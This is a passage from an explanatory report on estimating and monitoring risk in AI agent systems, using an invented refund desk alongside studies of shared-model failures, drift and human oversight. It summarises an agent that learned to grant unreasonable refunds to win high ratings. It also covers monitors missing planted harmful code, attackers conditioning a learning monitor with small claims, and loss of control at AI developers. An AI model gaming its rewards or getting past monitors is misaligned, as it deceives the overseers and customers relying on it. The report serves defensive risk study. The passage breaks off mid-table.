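The same source suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. A rate of 2% and a factor of three would give an estimate of 6%. The assessor has to judge what factor to use. If the simulation produces no failures, the method doesn't work, because the estimate is zero whatever the factor. The assessor can then start from the highest rate that the test has not ruled out. After 300 runs without a failure, that is about 1%, so a factor of three would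 give an estimate of about 3%.

### What published evaluations leave out

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works written mainly to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Most lacked a comparison that could show what interaction had contributed.

| What Yang and colleagues looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| A single-agent comparison, where the failure could be inherited or amplified | 6 of 21 works |
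| A comparison that varied the relation between agents, where a single agent would make no sense | 12 of 36 works |
| An explicit map of which events depended on which, among works that recorded full traces | 1 of 20 works |
| The exact number of agents | 18 of 44 works |

Some works belong to both of the first two groups. The works with missing comparisons still show that attacks on a team can succeed, but they often don't establish whether a single agent would have failed in the same way.

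Thirteen of the works calculated an attack success rate, but the rates are hard to compare because they are not all based on the same count. Suppose an attacker sends the refund desk ten forged claims, each of which produces four messages between components, and six claims succeed because of one bad message each. The success rate is 60% per claim but 15% per message, so the shop should not use a published rate as an estimate for its own desk.

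The audit also found few tests under realistic conditions. Ten works used deception games or negotiation, and many others relied on synthetic tasks. *Workerville* (2026), for example, makes more careful comparisons by running 210 workplace tasks under 16 organisational arrangements and keeping the task and model the same in each comparison.

### How tests mislead

A test can change more than the tester intended. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on safety questions, both directly and inside software that organised their work. One arrangement split each question among several workers and combined their answers, and the average safety score fell by 7.3 percentage points. The splitting had also removed the multiple-choice options from most workers' instructions, so the drop may not have come from dividing the work itself. In a separate experiment, switching between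 multiple-choice and open questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the question sets. The scoring method changed along with the format, so we cannot tell from that difference how safe the models were.

An average across models can hide opposite effects. Under the same arrangement, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of whether models flatter users fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. The average is a rise of only 1 point, although a company using either model would see a large change.

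Results also depend on the scoring method. Gringras used an AI judge and found that a simpler keyword-based method would have changed four of five exploratory findings, reversing some. AI judges also make errors. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the AI grader's scores for individual proposals had a correlation of only 0.57 with those of human raters. At the refund desk, the assessor can avoid the need for an AI judge by preparing claims whose correct payment is known and comparing that amount with the money sent.

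Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. If the assessor checks all 57 combinations of the desk's components, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about three harmless combinations will appear dangerous. The assessor should repeat any check that raises an alarm, using new claims, before redesigning the desk.

Finally, the tested system may no longer be the one in use. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, someone who rewords an agent's instructions or gives it a new tool is in effect testing a different agent, so the assessor should record which versions of the planning agent and the memory each test used.

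Repeating every test each week may cost too much. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing a smaller set of tests on ten benchmarks for agents. With only 20% of the tasks, a method that groups tasks into categories and samples from them gave the most accurate estimates on five of the ten. Sampling this way is useful for tracking the desk's overall success rate, but a small sample could leave out the one combination that matters. The shop should therefore rerun the tests for its most serious loss scenarios on every new version.

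## Estimate likelihood and trace how failures spread

The shop knows from its tests how often the refund desk fails on one kind of claim. To estimate its yearly loss from that rate, it also needs to know how many such claims arrive each year and how often two safeguards fail on the same claim. A mistake that enters the desk's memory can cause more mistakes, so the shop also has to estimate how far a failure spreads.

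### Write out the path from hazard to loss

In scenario-based estimation, the assessor splits a loss scenario into steps and gives each step a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for AI that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. This version combines how often the first event occurs, how likely the remaining steps are to follow, and how much harm results.

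Suppose the refund desk receives ten claims a day with forged repair reports. Two AI models from different developers review every report, and the desk pays only if both accept it. In tests, each model missed 5% of forgeries. The path to paying a forged claim has three steps: the claim arrives, the first reviewer accepts the report, and the second reviewer accepts it too.

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For the second reviewer, the assessor needs the miss rate for forgeries that have already fooled the first reviewer. Those are probably harder to spot, so the second reviewer's measured miss rate of 5%, which is an average over all forgeries, is probably too low. Using it anyway would imply that both reviewers miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of the 3,650 forgeries a year, and that the shop makes about 9 wrongful payments.

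### When both reviewers miss for the same reason

In this example, the reading agent sends both reviewers only the report's first page, which is enough to judge nearly every report. In a few forgeries, the only evidence is on the second page. Both reviewers accept these, although each correctly judges the page it received.

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for shared causes, the beta-factor model. Let *q* be the share of forgeries that each reviewer misses, and let β (beta) be the share of those misses that come from a cause affecting both reviewers. The probability that both miss a forgery is

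βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers misses with a shared cause, and the second covers forgeries that both reviewers miss for separate reasons. If a fifth of the misses have a shared cause, the result is 1% + 0.16% = 1.16%, or about 42 wrongful payments a year. The second reviewer therefore accepts about 23% of the forgeries that the first has accepted (1.16% / 5%).

| Share of misses with a shared cause (β) | Both reviewers miss | Wrongful payments a year |
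|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 9 |
| 10% | 0.70% | 26 |
| 20% | 1.16% | 42 |
| 50% | 2.56% | 94 |
| 100% | 5% | 183 |

Raising β from zero to just 10% almost triples the number of payments. To estimate β, the shop has to give both reviewers the same forgeries, rather than different claims, and count how many get past both. With 1,000 forgeries, it should expect both reviewers to miss about 12 if β is 20%, and two or three if the reviewers are independent.

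A figure of 20% may be optimistic for two language models, because the errors of Kohli's nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391. If two reviewers each missed 5% of forgeries and their errors had that correlation, about 2.1% of forgeries would get past both, or 77 payments a year.

The shop can also use the formula to choose a repair. If engineers halved the mistakes that each reviewer makes for its own reasons, wrongful payments would fall only from 42 to 38 a year. If they instead gave the second reviewer the whole report, without changing either reviewer, wrongful payments would fall to about 7, because the second reviewer would miss only the 4% of forgeries that it misses for its own reasons.

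### Give a range and list what is missing

None of these inputs is exact. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that each central estimate is within a factor of two of the true value.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged claims a day | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer accepts the forgery | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Second reviewer accepts it, given that the first did | 12% | 23% | 46% |
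| Wrongful payments a year, multiplying down the column | 5 | 42 | 339 |

The bottom row exaggerates the uncertainty, because the three estimates are unlikely to all be far off in the same direction. Analysts usually account for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each step from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, the 90% range for the total is roughly 13 to 141 payments. At £120 each, the shop would lose about £1,500 to £17,000 a year, with a central estimate of about £5,100.

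The errors may well be related. If a new program makes forgery easier, more forged claims will arrive and each reviewer will probably miss more of them. In that case, the true range is closer to the one in the table.

The assessor also has to state what the path leaves out. This one omits other kinds of forgery, valid claims that the reviewers refuse, and bad decisions that become precedents. It assumes that forgers don't learn. If they discovered that nobody reads the second page, they could make the first page of every forgery look perfect, and the desk might pay nearly all ten forgeries a day. The 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper raised the same problem for AI risk in general. Analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios, so many current estimates may work best as lower bounds.

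### FAIR, event trees and Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues consider Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) the most mature attempt to bring insurance-style figures to cyber security. The analyst estimates how often a threat occurs, how likely it is to succeed and how much a success costs. FAIR uses "vulnerability" to mean the probability of success rather than a weakness in a particular component. For the forged reports, the central estimate is 3,650 × 1.16% × £120, or about £5,100 a year.

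FAIR therefore gives the same answer as the path above if the analyst enters 1.16%, but that one figure must include the whole effect of the interaction between the reviewers. Jackson and colleagues note that some models of this type treat their variables as independent or only weakly related. An analyst who assumed independence here would enter 0.25% and get about £1,100.

Probabilistic risk assessment comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. A 1975 study of American reactors was the first to use fault trees and event trees on a large scale to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. An event tree starts from one event, such as a burst pipe, and splits at each safeguard according to whether it works. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch. The method suits systems whose failures engineers can list in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider probabilistic risk assessment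 a poor fit for AI without major changes, because AI models work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and their mistakes can look like correct answers.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the approach to AI in 2025. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, the assessor starts with a structured list of the system's aspects: its capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor then asks how these aspects could cause harm, alone or together, and considers harm from competence as well as incompetence. At the refund desk, for example, the planning agent's skill at following the item-by-item rule contributed to the loss on the chairs. Finally, the assessor traces paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and places each risk in a band instead of giving it an exact probability.

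A likelihood band is a sensible choice when the evidence is thin, and the method requires assessors to record the assumptions behind it. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of those colleagues, and they cite no comparison of its bands with later outcomes.

Bayesian networks represent dependence directly. The analyst draws each uncertain fact as a point, draws arrows from causes to effects, and gives each point a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. For the forged reports, one point represents whether the only sign of forgery is on the second page, which is true of 1% of forgeries, and arrows run from it to both reviewers. If the sign is only on the second page, both reviewers miss the forgery. Otherwise, each independently misses about 4% of forgeries. The network gives the same 1.16% chance that both miss a forgery as the beta-factor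 formula, and also shows why they fail together.

The analyst can also update a network's probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose an audit finds a forgery that the first reviewer accepted. The probability that its only flaw was on the second page rises from 1% to 20%, because 1 in 5 of the forgeries that reviewer misses are flawed only there.

Networks become hard to fill in as the number of causes grows. A point with ten causes, each either present or absent, needs a table with 1,024 rows. A standard network also cannot contain loops, such as the desk's retraining on its own approvals. The analyst can represent the loop by drawing a separate copy of the desk for each week, with arrows from one week's approvals to the next week's planning agent, but every copy adds probabilities to estimate.

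Dependence between inputs takes a lot of work to model with any method. Five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independence, which they say is rarely justified. They conclude that a model should have few inputs. For the refund desk, a three-step path with one well-measured shared cause is more useful than a network of thirty points whose tables the assessor has guessed.

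### Where the probabilities come from

The shop can measure most of its inputs, because forged claims are common enough to count and easy enough to imitate. Jackson and colleagues describe three sources of evidence for estimating large-scale harm from AI, each with serious weaknesses. Benchmarks can show that a model has an ability but are a poor guide to how often anyone will use it to cause harm. Incident records are patchy, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether an AI model helped. Experts can fill the gaps, but few know both AI and the field at risk, and they struggle to give informed estimates without initial data.

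Some researchers have therefore used language models to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues cite promising results, including estimates that correlate strongly with human estimates. They also cite evidence that such models are biased towards situations that are well represented in their training data, and that different models give different estimates. The method is also circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed.

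An assessor with weak inputs can use sensitivity analysis to find out which ones matter, by changing one input, keeping the rest fixed and seeing how far the answer moves. At the refund desk, doubling the number of forgeries doubles the loss, while halving the reviewers' separate mistakes reduces it by only a tenth. The shop should therefore spend its time counting forgeries and finding shared causes. A more detailed model would not help if its extra inputs were guesses, and experts at the workshop warned that such detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

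### When one failure causes the next

So far, each forged claim has stood alone. But each one that the desk pays becomes a precedent, which may lead the planning agent to approve another bad claim. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The first failure causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

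1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 5 when R is 0.8 and 20 when R is 0.95. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. In practice, the failures could keep spreading until no claims are left to affect or someone stops them.

When R is close to 1, a small change in the desk can greatly change the expected total. Suppose the planning agent consults each precedent on 1% of claims, or 140 times a week, and each precedent expires after a week. If 0.57% of these consultations create a new bad precedent, R is 0.8. If 0.68% do, R is 0.95 and the expected total is four times as large. By the formula for comparing two failure rates, a tester would need more than 80,000 runs in each arm to tell 0.57% from 0.68%.

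Making R small is easier than measuring it precisely. If someone caught half the bad decisions before the memory stored them, R would fall from 0.95 to 0.475, and the expected total would fall from 20 to about 2. Keeping precedents for half as long would have the same effect. If the shop kept precedents for two weeks, R would rise to 1.9.

A few incidents can also give a misleading picture of the desk. If further failures occur at random and R is 0.8, about 45% of first failures cause no others, but occasional long chains raise the average to 5. A manager who had seen three isolated mistakes might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that mistakes at the desk do not spread.

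The formula treats every failure as equally able to cause others. That is a fair approximation for precedents in one memory, but not for a network in which a few members are connected to almost all the others.

### When many firms depend on one model

Finance offers the most developed examples of such networks because economists were studying how failures spread between banks long before banks used AI agents. Firms that share an AI model can also fail together, even if no failure spreads from one to another.

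Suppose 100 shops run refund desks on the same AI model, and each desk has a 1% chance of a disaster on any given day. On average, one desk a day has a disaster. If the disasters are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is below one in ten million. If a fault in the shared model causes a fifth of each desk's disasters (a beta factor of 0.2), the average is still about one a day, but all 100 desks fail together about once every 500 days. With 1,000 shops, such days would be just as frequent, and each would affect all 1,000 desks.

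Nagaraj and Lee (2026) develop this argument mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. For a single agent, they define expected harm as the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by how far its effects reach. For a group of agents built on one model, they prove that the average loss on the worst days cannot fall below a certain level, however large the group grows. Dividing the agents into segments can limit how far a failure spreads between segments, but it does not lower that level, because all the segments use the same model.

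They also consider agents that defer to one another. Deference multiplies the average harm and raises the floor. If agents defer more under stress, the group can fail together even without a shared outside shock.

The paper's strongest conclusion is that only prevention, not monitoring, can reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster. This follows from its assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action. The assumption is reasonable for a trade that takes effect at once, but it doesn't hold for the refund desk's check on order totals, which holds a payment before the money leaves. That check would count as prevention in the paper's terms, so the lesson for the shop is to put its checks before the payment. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative.

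*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates an attack on a company that supplies AI services to banks, in an invented system of 60 suppliers and 220 banks. A typical supplier serves 32 banks, and the largest serves 194. An attack can spread from one supplier to another that serves the same bank. Each compromised supplier can then damage the operations of the banks it serves, and badly damaged banks pass losses to the banks that lent to them.

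In Leytes's simulation, attacks that began at the most critical suppliers caused average losses about 8.3 times as large as attacks that began at middle-ranking ones, but their criticality scores were only about 3.1 times as high. An assessor who scored suppliers one at a time would have understated the difference. However, Leytes chose the rules that gave critical suppliers more customers, so the simulation shows what follows from that choice and is not evidence about real banks. Leytes says none of the results should be read as a forecast for a real institution.

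Regulators have similar concerns. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the international Financial Stability Board, asked firms to prepare for severe disruption that affects many of them at once or comes through technology they share. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a policy note from the European finance forum SUERF, lists model uniformity among five features of AI that could worsen financial crises.

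The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) distinguish an outage, whose effects can spread within minutes, from correlated errors that build up slowly across firms. People may notice the slow errors only when they compare firms. Each of the 100 shops might dismiss a few odd refunds, but someone with all the records would see the same mistake at all of them. Consortium members therefore suggested that effective tests may have to involve several firms together.

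### When agents react to one another

Agents can also cause a crisis by reacting sensibly. Suppose investors fear that a fund is in trouble. If many withdraw, the fund has to sell assets cheaply, and those who stay lose money. Anyone who expects others to leave therefore has a good reason to leave first, even if the fund was sound to begin with.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated this choice for the European Central Bank with two kinds of artificial investor. One kind learned by trial and error, as many trading algorithms do. The other used language models that reasoned from a written description. The two kinds differed markedly in how many withdrew under the same economic conditions. The researchers conclude that financial stability may depend as much on how the AI makes decisions as on the state of the economy.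 A run-risk estimate based on one kind of investor may therefore not hold for the other.

Better models do not necessarily make the whole market safer. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), more capable models were more alike in failing to correct the market's mistakes. Prices became more accurate when the models' shared reasoning was accurate, but their similarity became a weakness when they all received the same misinformation. It is not yet known whether this happens outside finance.

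*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models in simulated financial systems repeatedly produced collective failures without being told to cause trouble. Each agent was trying to protect itself or the person it served. The paper also reports that some arrangements stabilised the system by letting agents make credible commitments to one another, which suggests a remedy other than improving each agent.

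The Bank of England is considering the same possibility in real markets. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined in November what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. The committee warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify price swings and cash shortages.

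### Measured behaviour and assumed systems

In some of these financial studies, researchers observed how real AI models behaved in an invented market, while in others they invented both the market and the behaviour.

| Study | What the researchers observed | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Choices of learning algorithms and language models | The fund and the economy |
| *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* | Choices of language models | The market and the information in it |
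| *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* | Choices of language models | The financial system and its rules |
| Leytes | Nothing outside the simulation | The suppliers, the banks and how damage spreads |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Nothing outside the mathematics | The agents, their links and all the numbers |

The first three studies show that actual models can behave in ways that affect a whole system. The last two show what would follow if certain connections existed, which helps a regulator decide what to measure, such as how many banks use the same supplier. None of these studies measures how often such failures occur in real markets.

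An assessor should make the same distinction within a single estimate. At the refund desk, the 5% miss rates come from tests. The figure of ten forgeries a day might come from records, which include only the forgeries that somebody eventually detected. The 20% share of common misses is an assumption until the shop runs both reviewers on the same claims. The estimate of 42 payments a year depends on all three inputs, so it is modelled even though some of them are measured.

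### What the law asks for

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to estimating and modelling systemic risks. The risk modelling requirement covers providers of the most advanced models, who have special duties under the EU's AI Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and experts have not agreed on what they are.

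California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that address severe harms. Carlucci and colleagues argue that neither California's law nor the EU's code defines loss of control completely enough for consistent oversight. Two developers could therefore both comply while using different definitions of the event whose probability they estimate.

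### Whether loss of control can have a number

Carlucci and colleagues decided against estimating the probability that an AI developer would lose control of its coding agents because, they argue, every stage of the calculation fails. Nobody has an established way to split loss of control into steps that an analyst can quantify. A rate can't be calculated because no catastrophic case has occurred. Tests of whether models are inclined to misbehave are too immature to supply reliable inputs. They also declined to rank the hazards they found, because a ranking based on public information would seem more precise than it is. They leave the ranking to people inside a company who have its incident records.

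Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful about quantifying risk, although they accept that nobody can check a model of catastrophic risk against catastrophes that have not happened. Companies and governments still have to decide which risks are intolerable and which safeguards to pay for. Jackson and colleagues think building a model is useful even before it produces a figure, because it forces analysts to state their assumptions and shows where evidence is missing.

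The two positions overlap, and Sean Fillingham and Jakub Kryś helped to write both papers. Carlucci and colleagues do not object to quantifying the risk of cyber attacks, where analysts have a standard list of attack steps and decades of records. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on deliberate misuse of AI and cover only part of loss of control. The remaining disagreement is about whether it is worth starting to quantify the risk of loss of control now.

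Carlucci and colleagues are right that an overall probability would have little evidence behind it. But developers can already measure parts of the path. A developer could plant harmful changes in a copy of its code and count how many its monitor misses, or time how long staff take to stop an agent. These figures would show how much protection the developer has if a real agent attempts something harmful, though not how often one will. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest validating parts of a model by experiment when nobody can validate the whole.

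### When a ranking is more useful than a probability

A shop choosing its next repair may not need to know how many forgeries it receives. Giving the second reviewer the whole report cuts wrongful payments by 83%, while halving both reviewers' separate mistakes cuts them by 10%. These percentages are the same whether the shop receives five forgeries a day or twenty. The first repair is better as long as at least about 4% of the reviewers' misses have a shared cause. The assessor can therefore be confident about which repair is better while being very unsure of both the number of forgeries and the share of misses with a shared cause.

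Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about using several models together. Two models might estimate very different yearly damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. That agreement is encouraging, particularly if the models rest on different assumptions. But if they share an assumption, such as that the reviewers are independent, they can agree and both be wrong.

A ranked list of scenarios is more useful than a single figure when the shop is deciding what to repair or investigate first, and when its estimates are too uncertain to support one number. The ranking should include the reason for each position and the assumption that, if wrong, would change it. It should also keep rare, severe losses visible, so a scenario that could close the shop belongs near the top even if nobody can say whether its chance of happening this year is 1% or 0.01%.

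Some decisions depend on an amount, so a ranking is not enough. A regulator with a legal threshold has to know whether a system exceeds it, and an insurer has to set a price. The shop also needs an amount if sending the whole report to the second reviewer costs £3,000 a year. At the central estimate, this repair prevents about 35 wrongful payments and saves £4,200, but at the low end of the range it saves only about £1,300. Before paying for it, the shop should run both reviewers on the same forged claims to replace its guess about shared misses with a measurement.

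## Watch for drift and reassess when the system changes

The shop's tests and estimates describe the refund desk as it was when the assessor examined it. The desk, its staff and its customers have all changed since then, and together these changes can make the desk dangerous without any component failing. The assessor therefore has to detect gradual changes and decide which ones make an earlier result unusable.

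### A model that learns from its own decisions

Suppose the desk wrongly approves 1% of claims at launch, and each weekly retraining on its own approvals multiplies that rate by 1.1. The rate would be 1.1% after one week, 1.21% after two, and about 12% after 26.

Whether such a loop settles or runs away depends on how strongly a model's output affects its next training data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple rule for repeated retraining:

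fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

Here fₜ is the current model's prediction, and αf* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. The feedback strength β measures how much the prediction changes the outcome, and δ is a penalty that engineers can add in training to discourage large predictions. Hardt's example is a website that predicts how long people will watch each video. People watch good videos for longer, but the site also displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases their watch time.

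Suppose people would watch a video for two minutes on its quality alone. If each predicted minute adds half a minute of watching, the prediction settles at four minutes. If each adds 1.1 minutes, the prediction grows without limit. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty makes the predictions settle even when feedback is strong, and that they then rank the videos by quality. The predicted times can still be badly wrong. With β at 1.1 and δ at 0.2, the prediction for this video settles at 20 minutes. A correct ranking may be enough for a video site, but the shop has to pay the right amount.

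The refund desk's growth factor of 1.1 plays the same role as β. Feedback may also be stronger for some claims than others. Mistakes on orders for several items could multiply while mistakes on single items die out, so the shop should track the two separately.

Researchers studied these loops long before AI agents became common. Hardt cites work from 2018 and 2019 on predictive policing and online recommendations. By 2024, several groups had found that models trained repeatedly on generated text could degenerate, which is known as model collapse. Others had found that fresh or accumulated real data could prevent it. More recently, researchers have run experiments on agents that change while in use.

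*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that remembered its past cases, and tested it with ten queries after every ten rounds. The agent's safety held steady until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund and had started to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. By contrast, models that trained themselves on their own data became less safe gradually. Ten queries are too few to measure the size of the collapse, and the models are now old, but an agent at the refund desk could easily learn to use refunds the same way.

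In a related test with prepared memories, Shao and colleagues told agents to treat the memories as references, not rules. This simple remedy lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%, still above the rate of zero without any memories.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied an agent that reads its own notes and adds to them but never deletes any. Of 220 runs that started with 90% of the notes false, nearly all ended with notes that were either close to clean or almost entirely false. Only 3.6% ended in between, and the average described just 8.2% of the runs. So even if one copy of the refund desk still works well after a simulated month, another might not. The assessor should run several copies and report how many went wrong.

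Chen and colleagues also found that the timing of corrections mattered more than their number. Without corrections, 47% of runs ended with mostly false notes. Adding a fixed number of verified notes reduced this to between 20% and 40%, with earlier additions reducing it more. A filter that admitted only notes consistent with the existing ones made outcomes worse, because it protected false notes once they were the majority. For the refund desk, this suggests checking precedents against the courier's records, starting in the first week, rather than only against other precedents. The percentages will not carry over, because the agent in these runs picked notes at random, and ranking them by relevance instead changed the share of bad outcomes by 50 percentage points.

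*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing each lesson before an agent stores it, then keeping, refining or rejecting it. For example, the desk could test the lesson "refund each damaged item separately" on orders where the courier had already replaced an item.

### Set the alarm against the launch level

Managers often look for a sudden jump. At the refund desk, they might set an alarm to go off when the rate rises by more than one percentage point in a week. The table compares that alarm with one that goes off when the rate is more than two percentage points above its launch level.

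| Week | Wrong approvals | Rise in the past week | Rise since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1.0% | – | – |
| 11 | 2.9% | 0.26 points | 1.85 points |
| 12 | 3.1% | 0.29 points | 2.14 points |
| 25 | 10.8% | 0.98 points | 9.83 points |
| 26 | 11.9% | 1.08 points | 10.92 points |

The weekly alarm first sounds in week 26, and the other alarm in week 12. At £120 a claim and 14,000 claims a week, the drift has cost the shop about £1.6 million by week 26 and £190,000 by week 12, beyond what it would have lost at the launch rate.

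These figures assume that the shop knows the true failure rate, but it has to estimate the rate by auditing a sample. Under the formula for comparing two failure rates, distinguishing 1% from 1.1% takes about 163,000 audited claims in each group, more than the desk decides in 11 weeks. Distinguishing 1% from 3% takes about 770 per group. An alarm set at 2% would sound in week 8, four weeks earlier than one set at 3%, but would need about 2,300 per group. The auditors must check each claim against the customer's letter and the courier's records, because the desk's own data counts every approval as correct.

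*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines drift as divergence from an explicit reference. If managers reset that reference after every retraining, the alarm based on it can miss gradual drift, just as the weekly alarm does. The weekly alarm is still worth keeping for sudden changes, such as the one in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

### People check less when errors are rare

The approver changes too. Older research shows that people are bad at finding rare things. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the trials, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that radiologists also missed more cancers in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, than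 in a test where it was common.

Accurate software can have the same effect. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues asked people to search images with help from a simulated AI model. When the model was very accurate, people were less likely to notice its mistakes. They were worse at finding targets it had missed than at rejecting false ones it had marked.

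A better planning agent can still reduce the number of wrong payments that get through, even though the approver misses a larger share of them. Suppose the approver reads 100 letters a day and misses errors at the laboratory rates. If 50 of the payments are wrong, 3.5 get through on average. If 10 are wrong, 1.6 do, and if only one is wrong, 0.3 do. The danger is that the shop measures the approver when errors are common and keeps using the 7% miss rate after it has risen to 30%.

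Recent studies of AI agents find similar weaknesses. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who reviewed a long record of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. One became more careful after the AI cited an article that did not exist. An obvious mistake can make people check more carefully, but the approver may never hear about an overpayment like the one for the chairs.

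A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. Anthropic uses the figure to argue for its automatic alternative, but acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians, respondents verified 70% of AI-drafted text on average, but the survey could not show whether they were complacent or sensibly concentrating on the riskiest passages.

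The shop can find out by planting claims that it knows to be wrong. Planted claims may also help the approver. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried several remedies for missed rare targets, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. The bursts also caused more false alarms. An approver who started each shift with 20 practice claims, half of them wrong, might therefore catch more overpayments but refuse more valid refunds. The shop has to count both, and keep the practice claims out of the memory and the training data.

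### Customers and other systems adapt

Feedback can also pass through people outside the shop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of loop, paraphrased here with invented examples.

| Loop | How it works | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Decisions change how much of the data comes from each group | Customers with refused claims stop claiming, so fewer claims like theirs reach the desk |
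| Individual | A decision changes a person, and the change enters later data | An easy refund encourages a customer to claim more often |
| Outcome | A decision changes the outcome that the model learns from | The desk pays readily for one brand of kettle, so more people report faults in it |
| Model | Training or test data depends on earlier decisions | The retraining process uses only approved claims |

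Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other. *How Does AI Transform Cyber Risk Management?* (Zeijlemaker, Lemiesa and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study, identified three new feedback loops using a literature review, expert workshops and an analysis of the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. In the first, defenders use decoys to mislead attackers, who then adjust. In the second, attackers disable an AI-based defence, which lets them attack the systems behind it. In the third, misused AI tools produce further attacks for as long as nobody detects them.

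An attacker could use the two-step loop at the refund desk. They could first submit small claims for several items, so that split payments look normal to a monitor that learns from past orders, and then submit larger false claims. The extended abstract *How AI Shapes Cyber Risk Management* also describes an older loop, the "capability trap", in which short-term pressure leads an organisation to postpone patches, monitoring and training. The weaker defences then allow more incidents, which leave even less time for that work.

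Zeijlemaker and colleagues recommend adding deception to security standards and dealing with AI systems that drift. Their loops are qualitative and meant as a foundation for future simulations, so an assessor can use the study to decide what to look for but not to estimate how fast any loop runs.

### Use FRAM to find drift in ordinary work

The control structure shows who controls what, but drift often comes from ordinary work in which nobody takes an unsafe action. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines that work. The assessor lists the main activities and describes each by up to six aspects.

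| Aspect | Meaning | When the approver decides on a held payment |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity or what it transforms | A held payment and the customer's letter |
| Output | The result | An approval or a refusal |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The letter is available |
| Resource | What it uses up | The approver's time |
| Control | What regulates it | The refund rules |
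| Time | Limits on its timing | A decision by the end of the day |

The assessor then links the activities wherever the output of one is an aspect of another. For example, the approver's decision is an input to retraining. Next, the assessor asks how much each output normally varies in accuracy and timing, and what would happen if several were at the poor end of their acceptable range at the same time.

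Suppose the approver normally reads 100 letters a day at four minutes each, which takes 400 minutes of a 480-minute shift. In a busy week, the desk receives 15% more claims, the payment tool holds a 15% larger share of them, and each letter takes 15% longer to read. Any one of these changes alone would raise the total to 460 minutes, which still fits. Together they raise it to 400 × 1.15³, or about 608 minutes, so the approver has to skim.

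The overload can then reinforce itself. When the approver skims, more wrong approvals enter the training data, so the next planning agent orders more payments that the tool has to hold, and the approver's queue grows again.

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to model four main activities at their generic AI developer: assigning work to the coding agent, writing code, reviewing and accepting it, and monitoring the agent. Two background activities supplied the computing infrastructure and the policies. They found four ways safeguards could weaken without any safeguard failing. The refund desk examples are invented.

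| Pattern | At the AI developer | At the refund desk |
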